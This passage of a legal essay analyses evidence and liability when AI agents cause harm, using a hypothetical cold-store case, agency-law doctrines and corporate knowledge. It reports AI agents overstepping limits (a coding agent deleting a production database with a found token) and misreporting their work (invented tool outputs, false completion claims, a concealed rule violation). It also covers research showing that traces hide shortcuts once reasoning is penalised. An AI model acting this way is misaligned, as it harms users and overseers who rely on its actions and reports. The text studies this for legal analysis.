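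A reasoning trace can omit things that influenced the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) tests this by putting hints in questions. If a hint changes a model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. Across 12 models and 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A different scoring method put the average at 82.6%, so the figure depends partly on how strictly one reads the traces. On either measure, an omission from a trace is weak evidence. If the trace from 13:00 does not mention the wholesaler's email, the email may still have been in the model's input, and may even have affected what the model did.

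Training can make traces less informative. Google described an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) summarises it, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives a longer account. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that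 the behaviour was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning.

A trace can still contain damaging evidence. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its trace, the model recognised a clear rule and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule and reasoned about concealing this. Its message to the user hid the violation, so an investigator with only that message would have missed it.

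The deployer may not have a full trace to preserve. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary is even further removed from whatever drove the action than the original text is, because a model usually writes the summary too.

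### Explanation: the agent's own account

Agents sometimes report actions they did not take. *AgentDecept* (2026) documents several cases from tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to clean up a Gmail account, ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX hit login and other errors while returning an Amazon purchase, then invented tool outputs and return numbers and claimed success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to add and remove songs on Spotify, added songs but abandoned the removals, and its report mentioned only the additions. That report contained no false statement about the additions, so an investigator could detect the omission only by comparing the report with the original request.

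The problem also occurs in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described online and found that an agent misrepresented its own actions in 679 cases, or 10.3% of them. One user learned that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Both percentages are shares of known failures, so they do not show how often agents misreport overall. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also complete a task and still misdescribe what it saw or made.

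Asking the agent to check its answer may make it more likely to lie. *The Agent Knew* (2026) stopped agents after their last tool result and had them write a final report under several prompts, keeping everything else the same. A reminder to check the report against the actions taken led to more lies than a neutral request did.

A false report does not by itself show an intention to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a completion report as unfaithful when it claims success that the record of actions does not support, but does not treat this mismatch as evidence of deliberate deception. The reasoning before a false report often contains no plan to mislead anyone. *why do models task game* gives "Let me summarize what I've done" as a typical example of such reasoning. Lawyers should be careful with the word "lie" because it implies a state of mind that the records may not establish.

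### Explanation: reading the model's internals

A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that accompany a certain kind of behaviour. *The Agent Knew* uses these internal states to forecast unauthorised actions and the false reports that follow them. *MCAIR* uses them to detect and correct false claims of completion. These methods are useful to an investigator mainly because they do not depend on what the model writes about itself.

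They would be hard to use at the cold store. An ordinary action log does not store the model's internal numbers, so someone with access to the same model would have to recreate the run, and the rerun may not match the original. The result would also be statistical. A pattern that usually precedes unauthorised actions makes such an action more likely in a given run, but it does not show why the agent silenced an alarm at 13:51.

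### The 19-minute gap and the "sensor fault" entry

A gap in a log is a problem only if something happened during it. If Northgate's log normally had an entry every five minutes, a 19-minute gap would point to a fault or a deletion, but if the agent wrote entries only when it acted, it might have been idle. Hashes and outside records together can narrow the possibilities.

| What happened from 13:20 to 13:39 | Numbers and hashes | Records at the model host and the controller |
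| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent was idle | Intact | No requests or commands |
| The agent worked but the logging failed | Intact | Requests or commands with no log entries |
| Someone deleted entries and left the rest alone | Broken | Requests or commands with no log entries |
| Someone deleted entries and rebuilt the chain | Intact, but different from any earlier copy outside Northgate | Requests or commands with no log entries |

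A logging failure and a skilful deletion look the same unless an outsider holds a hash from before the deletion. If Northgate's log has no hash chain, the middle column is unavailable, and the outside records can show that the agent was active but not why the entries are missing. The wholesaler should not assume a cover-up, and Northgate should not describe the agent as idle without checking with the host.

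The "sensor fault" entry raises a different problem, because it is in the log but may be wrong. The alarm system's history can confirm that the alarm was silenced at 13:51 and under which credentials. If the alarm system also stored the stated reason, and it matches the one in Northgate's log, then the log is less likely to have been edited later. But a match wouldn't show whether a sensor was faulty, because the entry is the agent's own account and proves at most what the agent wrote.

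To test the reason, an investigator would look at what the model received before 13:51. If two sensors disagreed, or one of them sent an error code, the explanation would have some basis. If the input contained only a high temperature reading, the agent had no evidence of a fault, and its own change at 13:00 was the more obvious cause. The wholesaler's sensor and an inspection of the cold store's sensors could then settle whether there actually was a fault. The investigator would also check the two earlier alarms. If the agent gave the same reason each time and engineers never found a defect, it may have given "sensor fault" as the reason for any alarm it silenced.

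## Whether the agent kept to its permissions, and whose act it was

The temperature change at 13:00 and the silenced alarm at 13:51 in Northgate's timeline may have ruined the stock. A court still has to decide whether Northgate had allowed these steps, and whether they count in law as Northgate's acts. The first answer does not settle the second. Employers have long been liable for things they told employees not to do, so a company may be liable even when its agent broke its permissions. A company that allowed a harmful step may also escape liability if it had good reason to think the step safe.

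### Ability, permission and purpose

An agent's abilities can differ from what its deployer has allowed it to do, and both can differ from the purpose of its instructions. All three differed in an incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on 25 April 2026.

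The day before, a coding agent (the program Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing. It encountered a credential that did not match and, to fix the problem, set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a digital key that Railway would accept, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. A single request erased the live customer database and the backups stored on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

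The agent was able to delete the database because its token allowed it to, but it did not have permission, since its job was in staging and the token was meant for domains. The deletion was still a very bad attempt to finish the task, and in that sense it served the purpose of the agent's instructions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision, and complained that Railway let tokens with broad powers reach across environments. That may be a good argument about who was careless, but it does not show that the agent had permission. A hotel cleaner's master key opens every room, but having the key does not give the cleaner permission to enter all of them. Crane also wrote that the agent "confessed in writing", but the confession deserves the same caution as any other account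 an agent gives after the event.

The cold store is different, because Northgate had permitted both steps.

| | PocketOS: database deleted | Cold store: setting raised | Cold store: alarm silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the agent able to do it? | Yes, with a token it found | Yes | Yes |
| Had the deployer allowed it? | No | Yes, without approval | Yes, without approval |
| Did it serve the purpose of the instructions? | Yes, though badly | Yes, it cut energy use | Unclear |

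Northgate could reply that permission to change temperatures in a cold store obviously covered only safe temperatures. Courts read limits into general words, and nobody would take this permission to include 30 °C. But 7 °C is harder to exclude, because many refrigerated medicines tolerate up to 8 °C and the 5 °C limit appeared only in the wholesaler's email.

### The agent as the company's instrument

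The simplest way to connect an agent's act to a company is to treat the agent as equipment. A company that starts a machine is responsible for what the machine does, and American agency law already treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) draws on corporate law to reach a similar result. Liability requires an act, and only people act, so he would treat what a company's algorithm does as the company's conduct.

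In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline blamed its chatbot for the answer it gave a passenger about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, but a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible. The chatbot had said he could claim the reduction after flying, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. The tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of that website and the airline as responsible for all of it. It awarded only C$650.88 in damages, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

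The passenger also had to prove negligence, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The main limit of the instrument route is that it establishes whose act it was but not whether the act was wrongful. It also works less well when several parties are involved. A developer that trains a model, a deployer that connects it to a building and a user who sets its goal have all used it in some sense.

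A defendant might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the company and the harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child. English courts usually hold that a child's act, even a deliberate one, does not break the chain.

California has gone further and banned one version of the argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

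AB 316 still lets a defendant present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. It does not give an injured person a new claim or divide responsibility between developer, deployer and user. The exception for foreseeability may prove the most important. A deployer cannot plead that the agent acted on its own, but it can plead that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. The evidence for the two arguments will often be identical, so judges will have to distinguish the permitted argument from the barred one.

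### Agency law by analogy

Agency law governs people who act for others, and its rules on authority closely resemble the permissions that companies give to software. An AI agent is not a legal agent, so a court could apply these rules only by analogy. The Restatement (Third) of Agency has three relevant rules, each tying an act to a principal, the person for whom the agent acts.

A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. Software has no beliefs that a court could test for reasonableness, so the court would have to ask how a reasonable person would have read the agent's instructions and permission settings. PocketOS's agent would fail this test, because a reasonable contractor asked to fix something in staging would not conclude that the client wanted its live database deleted.

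Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. The principal is bound if something it said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose a retailer puts a sales agent on its website and secretly forbids it to offer discounts. A customer who accepts a modest discount from the agent has a good case for holding the retailer to it. Someone who never dealt with the agent cannot use this rule.

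A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. If a company keeps 500 chairs after learning that its agent bought them without permission, it can hardly refuse to pay for them.

The analogy to agency law is attractive mainly because it separates a company's private limits on its agent from what outsiders could see. Treating the agent as mere equipment makes that distinction hard to draw. But much of agency law has no counterpart in software. A human agent agrees to act, owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for doing wrong. A court that drops those features is left mostly with rules for interpreting the company's own words and conduct.

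The analogy also assumes that everyone knows whom the agent serves, but an AI agent may also serve a hidden principal. Its developer shapes it through training, and sometimes through instructions that the deployer cannot read. A shopping agent could favour sellers that pay its developer while seeming to work only for the shopper. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the principal could sue. If the agent were an AI, the shopper would have to discover the arrangement and then find some other claim against the developer. A deployer accused of causing harm could cite evidence of a hidden principal to argue that the act was not the deployer's alone.

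### *Mobley v. Workday*: a software vendor as a legal agent

Lawyers often cite an American case about a software supplier as if it had made the software itself a legal agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose platform screens applicants for employers, and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

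Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Workday allegedly did this with software, but that made no difference because the statutes do not distinguish between delegating to "an automated agent versus a live human one". Judge Rita Lin gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. If that vendor were not an agent, it appeared to her that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

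The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed Mobley's allegations were true. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact claims concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, whatever the intention.

An employer cannot see Workday's scoring rules, which is a problem for the agency theory because a legal agent must be subject to the principal's control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. But customers have most of those rights over ordinary software too, so Chang adds a second test, which is how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. A searchable database of candidates carries none,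 so its supplier is not an agent. A recommendation that recruiters are free to reject, but almost never do, carries as much weight as an automatic rejection.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the company must also face claims in California. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that each customer switches on and configures the features. If the evidence supports this, it will be harder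 to prove the delegation on which the 2024 ruling relied.

*Mobley* is of limited use outside employment because it interprets the word "agent" in particular statutes. Its reasoning about delegation could still persuade a court that a company that takes over a function should be responsible for how its software performs that function.

### Vicarious liability and the employed algorithm

Vicarious liability would suit many injured people better than agency law, because it makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. But the July 2026 statement that Lavy and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rules it out for AI systems. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this is because a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable.

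Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes changing the law to get around this. A company would count as "employing" an algorithm if it had substantial control over the algorithm and derived substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm as if the algorithm were a human employee. He worries that companies can reduce their liability by replacing staff with software, and reports that some are already doing so. Courts could also draw on the large body of law on employees.

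The Taskforce's objection is serious, though, because a court that follows Diamantis has to treat the algorithm as capable of committing a wrong. In a negligence case, the court would have to decide what counts as careless conduct by software, perhaps by asking whether a human with the same information would have been careless. Under his test, an agent could also have two employers, since its developer may control and profit from it as much as its deployer does. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis himself set out criteria for any such scheme, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and concluded that most available schemes fail them.

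If courts treated AI agents as employees, they would need to adapt the rule about employees who depart from their task. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. A driver who takes a slightly longer route to buy lunch is on a *detour* and probably still within that scope. A driver who abandons the deliveries to visit a friend in another city is on a *frolic*, and the employer is not liable. Disobedience alone does not put an employee outside the scope. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus*, an English case of 1862, a driver blocked a rival's bus against written orders, and his employer still had to pay because he had been doing its work.

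An AI agent has no private life, so a court would have to look for something other than a personal motive. Under the Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. By that standard, PocketOS's agent was still acting within the scope of its work when it deleted the database. Like the bus driver who disobeyed his orders, it broke its permissions while doing its job.

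### Duties that a company cannot delegate

Under English law, some duties are non-delegable, which means a company remains responsible for them even when it has another person or a machine do the work. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. The Taskforce added an analysis of these duties to its final statement. According to Mishcon de Reya, a party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the party had to protect against, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

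In the statement's example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The Trust cannot escape liability by blaming a defect on the developer because, as Mandagere explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. It may be able to recover the money from the developer afterwards, but Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses that this depends on having a contractual route, so the indemnities in the purchase contract are crucial.

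A non-delegable duty is the strongest route for a claimant, who need not identify a careless employee or settle whether software can do wrong. Few claimants can use it, because courts recognise such duties only in certain relationships, usually where one party has taken responsibility for someone or something in its care. It is also unsettled how the duty applies to software. The traditional duty is to make sure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, so a patient would normally show that a doctor or contractor had been careless. When software makes the diagnosis, a court will need some other standard for deciding whether it was good enough.

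### Sorting cases by who planned the harmful step

*Acting with AI* offers a way to choose between these bodies of law. It classifies the harmful step, rather than the whole incident, by how the human and the agent divided the planning.

| Type of interaction | Who planned the step | Closest existing law | Who is likely to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | A human, step by step | Defective products and inadequate warnings | As for any other product |
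| Collaborative planning: human sets a goal | The agent chose the means | Independent contractors | Developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Collaborative planning: human follows the agent's advice | The agent advised and the human acted | Professional negligence and negligent misstatement | Depends on whether the human could see how unreliable the advice was |
| Autonomous drift | The agent replaced the goal | An employee's frolic | Developer, under strict product liability |

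A court would classify a harmful step by using the log to answer four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding, without asking for confirmation? If no chain connects the step to the goal, the step is drift. If the step connects to the goal but exceeds the permissions, it is still collaborative planning.

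One of the paper's own cases is somewhat hard to fit into the scheme. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

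Heyneman wanted the agent to get him into Davos, and sponsorship is a recognisable way to do that, so the agent had not drifted from its goal. But he had not authorised a payment of that size, and the agent did not ask him before making a binding commitment. The paper compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility may then fall on whoever built or supplied an agent that could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share that responsibility if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts.

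The comparison with a contractor is weaker than it looks, because the contractor rule protects a client from being sued by people the contractor has injured, and the businessman's complaint was contractual. His obvious argument is apparent authority, which would depend on what Heyneman had done to make the agent look authorised. In an ordinary contractor case, the injured person can also sue the contractor. Software can't be sued, so the paper moves the liability to the developer or deployer, which contractor law alone would not do. The control test also discourages supervision, because a user who supervises the agent's methods is more exposed to liability than one who states a goal and leaves the agent unsupervised. *Acting with AI* partly corrects for this by reducing the protection of users who knowingly relax control.

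Answering its second question also depends heavily on the log. An agent's stated subgoals may not be what drove it, and plausible reasoning in its trace could make drift look like an ordinary choice of means.

### The cold-store case under each route

| Route | Whose act? | Result for Northgate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | Northgate's, for both steps | Liable if the wholesaler also proves negligence, or has a claim that does not require it |
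| Actual authority | Northgate's, unless a court reads in a limit on safe temperatures | The same |
| Apparent authority | Not established | No liability by this route |
| Ratification | Not established | No liability by this route |
| Vicarious liability, current English law | No one can be vicariously liable for the agent | Liable only for a human employee's wrong |
| Employed algorithm | Northgate's, as employer | Liable if the agent's conduct would have been careless in a human |
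| Non-delegable duty | The duty is probably the store owner's | Probably no liability by this route |
| *Acting with AI* | Northgate's for the change of setting; uncertain for the alarm | Probably answerable as deployer, at least for the change |

The wholesaler's safest argument is that the agent was Northgate's instrument. This attributes both steps to Northgate without requiring a court to extend the law, and it would still work if the agent had exceeded its permissions. In California, AB 316 would stop Northgate from pleading that the agent acted autonomously. Northgate could still argue that the stock had spoiled before 13:00, that no one could have foreseen the harm, or that the wholesaler should have watched its own sensor.

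Apparent authority fails because the wholesaler never relied on the agent's power to change temperatures. The wholesaler did email a mailbox that Northgate had left to the agent, but that matters more to what Northgate knew than to whose act the temperature change was. Ratification fails because no one at Northgate is known to have learned of either step and then approved it. But the operations manager knew that the agent had silenced two similar alarms and, as far as the facts show, left its permission in place, which is good evidence that the agent had actual authority to silence the third.

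Diamantis's proposal would help the wholesaler most. A human operator who read that the stock had to stay below 5 °C and then chose 7 °C would clearly have been careless. The wholesaler would therefore not need to prove that anyone who set up or supervised the agent was at fault. It would need to show that the email had reached the model and persuade a court to adopt the proposal.

English law places a non-delegable duty on a business that takes custody of goods for payment, so the business remains responsible even if it hands the work to a contractor. If the store's owner took custody of the medicines on those terms, the wholesaler may have a better claim against the owner than against Northgate. The owner could then try to recover from Northgate under their contract. If the owner only rented out space, it probably does not owe this duty.

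Under *Acting with AI*, the change at 13:00 is collaborative planning. Northgate set the energy goal, and the agent warmed the store to meet it, putting someone else's goods at risk without asking. The contractor comparison might protect Northgate as the user, but Northgate is also the deployer that let the agent act without approval. The silenced alarm is harder to classify, because the only recorded clue to the agent's reason is the phrase "sensor fault". If the agent silenced the alarm to keep the store at 7 °C, that step served the energy goal. If nothing in the log connects the two, the step looks more like drift, and responsibility would move towards the developer. On that view, the less the agent's behaviour had to do with its assigned job, the better off Northgate would be.

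## What a company knows under existing law

Treating the agent as Northgate's instrument makes the temperature change and the silenced alarm Northgate's own acts, but it does not give Northgate a state of mind. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Corporate attribution* (2015) similarly distinguishes whether a company is responsible for what a human director did from whether it knew what the director knew. If a claim depends on knowledge, the claimant has to identify a person who had it and a rule that attributes that person's knowledge to the company.

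### Claims that depend on knowledge

The wholesaler can recover its $2.4 million through a negligence claim without proving that Northgate knew anything, and contract claims rarely depend on knowledge either. Evidence of knowledge still helps the wholesaler, because Northgate can hardly call a danger unforeseeable if one of its managers had seen the warnings.

In English law, a false statement is deceit only if its maker knew it was false, did not believe it or did not care whether it was true, as the House of Lords decided in *Derry v Peek* in 1889. An honest belief is a defence, even if it is unreasonable. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that a person is liable in deceit for an AI-generated statement only if they knew enough about its content and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true.

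Knowing receipt is a claim against someone who received trust property knowing that it came from a breach of trust. English courts ask whether the recipient knew enough to make it unconscionable to keep the property. If an AI agent handling a company's accounts accepts a payment of stolen pension money overnight, the claimant must still show that a human knew where the money came from. Helping a trustee commit the breach is a different wrong that depends on dishonesty. In *Royal Brunei Airlines SDN BHD v Tan* (1995), Lord Nicholls wrote that for this wrong the "Baden scale of knowledge is best forgotten". Judges had used that five-step scale to grade what a defendant knew.

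Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are paid on top of compensation. Most American states reserve them for malice or conscious disregard of others' safety. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a company pays punitive damages for an employee's wrong only if an officer, director or "managing agent" authorised or ratified it, knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others, or was personally guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. A company may therefore owe full compensation for what a junior employee did but no punitive damages.

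Many statutes punish only those who act "knowingly", "wilfully" or "recklessly". The Law Commission gives the example of section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it a crime to induce someone to enter an investment agreement by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement.

### Four states of mind

| State of mind | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
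| Actual knowledge | A person was aware of the fact | A sales manager reads the agent's advertisement for a "new" generator, knows that the generator is used, and leaves the advertisement online |
| Constructive knowledge | Reasonable inquiry would have revealed the fact | A finance officer never opens the monthly statements, which show that the payroll agent is underpaying staff |
| Recklessness | A person was aware of a risk and unreasonably took it | A director reads a test in which the agent invented profits in one email out of 50, then lets it write to investors unchecked |
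| Wilful blindness | A person strongly suspected the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it | An engineer warns that the agent seems to be copying a rival's database, and the manager orders the log switched off so that nobody can find out |

The finance officer in the second row may be honest. Constructive knowledge is enough under some civil rules, such as those that decide when a buyer takes property subject to someone else's rights, but it can never establish deceit.

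Recklessness is harder to prove against a company that uses an agent than the director's case suggests. The Law Commission imagines a company that leaves all its communications with investors to an AI system. The system learns to make false statements because they persuade more investors, and no employee reads what it sends. A prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it. But the company was not aware of any particular statement, and it may have had good reason to think the risk remote. Some American civil rules are easier for claimants to satisfy, because they also cover risks so obvious that the defendant should have known of them.

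The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant in *Global-Tech* had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The test has to be demanding because a person who meets it is treated as though they actually knew.

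Leaving an agent unsupervised is not enough to establish knowledge or wilful blindness. *Operational Agency* describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several sub-agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Such a general request is not evidence that the user knew about the copying or was wilfully blind to it. The case would be different if the user had noticed copied passages in an early draft and told the agent to stop listing its sources.

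### How to establish what a company knew

Lawyers and witnesses often say that "the company knew" something without saying who did. An investigator can avoid this by taking five steps for each fact in dispute:

1. Name the human who had the information. A department or a shared mailbox is not enough.
2. Establish that person's role at the time, from their actual duties as well as their job title.
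3. State the fact precisely. Knowing that an agent has silenced alarms is different from knowing that the alarms were genuine.
4. Establish when the person learned it, preferably from a dated message. A manager who learned of a danger after the loss did not know about it when it mattered.
5. Decide whether the fact was material to the role. A cleaner who overhears a conversation about alarms has no job that involves acting on it.

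The answers do not settle the matter, because legal systems disagree about whose knowledge counts and whether several people's knowledge can be combined.

### Imputation under American agency law

American courts generally start with section 5.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under that section, a court determining a principal's legal relations with a third party treats the principal as having notice of a fact that its legal agent "knows or has reason to know", if the fact is material to the agent's duties. "Reason to know" covers what someone should have inferred from the facts they already had.

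In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), a federal appeals court took a broad view of when notice to an agent counts as notice to the person who hired them. Homeowners had hired roofers, who bought shingles and opened the packages. The manufacturer's terms, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration, were printed on the wrapping. The court held that the homeowners could not plead ignorance of the terms, because their roofers had received notice of them while doing the job.

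The court referred to knowledge an agent acquires within the scope of their authority. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) likewise describes the rule as covering knowledge acquired in the course of the agency. The clause in section 5.03 has no such limit. The difference could decide a case if, for example, a building manager learns from a friend at a barbecue that an alarm model is faulty, because the fact is material to the manager's job but wasn't learned through it.

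There are two main exceptions. One covers an agent who owes someone else a duty of confidentiality, such as a lawyer who learned the fact from another client. The other, the adverse interest exception, covers an agent who acts against the principal. It is narrow because, as Loewenstein describes it, the agent must have acquired the knowledge in conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal. A manager who takes a competitor's bribe to ruin a customer's stock is working against the employer. One who hides alarms to protect a bonus for low energy bills is also saving the employer money, so the employer is still treated as knowing about the alarms. Even if the exception would otherwise apply, section 5.04 of the Restatement withholds it when the principal knowingly keeps the benefit or when a third party who dealt with the principal in good faith needs protection.

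Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* justifies imputation on the ground that people who gain by acting through others should not escape the consequences of that choice. Without the rule, a company would benefit from hiring managers who withheld bad news. The main objection is that imputation can treat a company as knowing something an employee never passed on, even if the company had a sensible reporting system. Some judges have justified imputation by arguing that agents usually tell their principals what they learn. On that view, proof that the agent kept quiet ought to rebut imputation. The Restatement does not allow this, because it places the risk of a silent employee on the employer. That seems fair for deciding who bears a loss, but much less fair for deciding whether a company deserves punishment.

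### The English "directing mind" and *Meridian*

Under English law, a court can treat a person's knowledge as a company's either under general agency law or because that person is the company's "directing mind and will". *Company Officers and Attribution of Knowledge*, a 1994 comment on the case *El Ajou v Dollar Land Holdings*, describes both routes. The second comes from Viscount Haldane's speech in *Lennard's Carrying Company*, a 1915 case about cargo lost when a ship with badly maintained engines ran aground.

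The directing mind is usually someone near the top, so large companies benefit most from the rule. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop overcharged a customer for washing powder because the manager had failed to check the display. The House of Lords held that the manager was not the company's directing mind, so Tesco avoided conviction by blaming him. In a company with three employees, the person who made the mistake would probably have been its directing mind.

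Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, argues that later lawyers read too much into Haldane's phrase. The company in *Lennard's* did little except own ships, so the man who ran it was also responsible for the engines. Large companies rarely have one person who fits the description for every purpose. Walker, a retired Supreme Court judge, prefers the phrase "the relevant responsible director or employee".

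The main break with the older approach came in the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Koo, the chief investment officer of Meridian, a Hong Kong fund manager, and Ng, a senior colleague, improperly used money under Meridian's management to help buy 49% of a New Zealand company. A New Zealand statute required anyone who knew they had become a substantial shareholder to give notice. Meridian gave none, and argued that it had not known, because neither its board nor its managing director had heard of the purchase.

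The Privy Council upheld the finding against Meridian without deciding that Koo was its directing mind. Lord Hoffmann said that a court first applies the company's constitution and company law, under which a board resolution, for example, is the company's decision. It then applies the general rules of agency. If these rules would defeat the purpose of the particular law, the court makes a special rule for it. The notice requirement existed to tell the market quickly who was buying, so what mattered was the knowledge of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not telling its board about the purchase.

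A special rule can treat what very junior staff know as the company's knowledge. Walker describes *Tesco Stores v Brent*, a 1993 case in which a supermarket sold an 18-rated video to a 14-year-old boy. The company had a defence if it had no reasonable grounds to believe he was under 18. The court looked at what the till attendant could see, since no one at head office sees the customers.

Whether the law treats a company as knowing something can also depend on the purpose of the claim. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), a company sued its own directors for using it in a fraud, and the defendants argued that the company had shared in the wrongdoing. The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to attribute the directors' conduct to the company in its claim against them. But Brick Court Chambers' *Stone & Rolls shelved* (2015) points out that the directors' fraudulent state of mind would count against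 the company if the victims of the fraud sued it.

*Meridian* is more convincing than the directing mind test because it prevents companies from using their senior managers' ignorance as a defence. But under *Meridian*, a company may not learn which employee's knowledge counted until the judgment, which is a serious objection when the result is a criminal conviction. The directing mind test is more predictable, but it gives a large company the most protection when middle managers do not pass bad news up.

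### Adding together what employees know

In the cases so far, at least one person knew everything that mattered. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading authority for attributing the combined knowledge of several employees to a company.

Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a bank customer named James McDonough went to the same branch, handed a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The bank's failure to report was a crime only if it was wilful.

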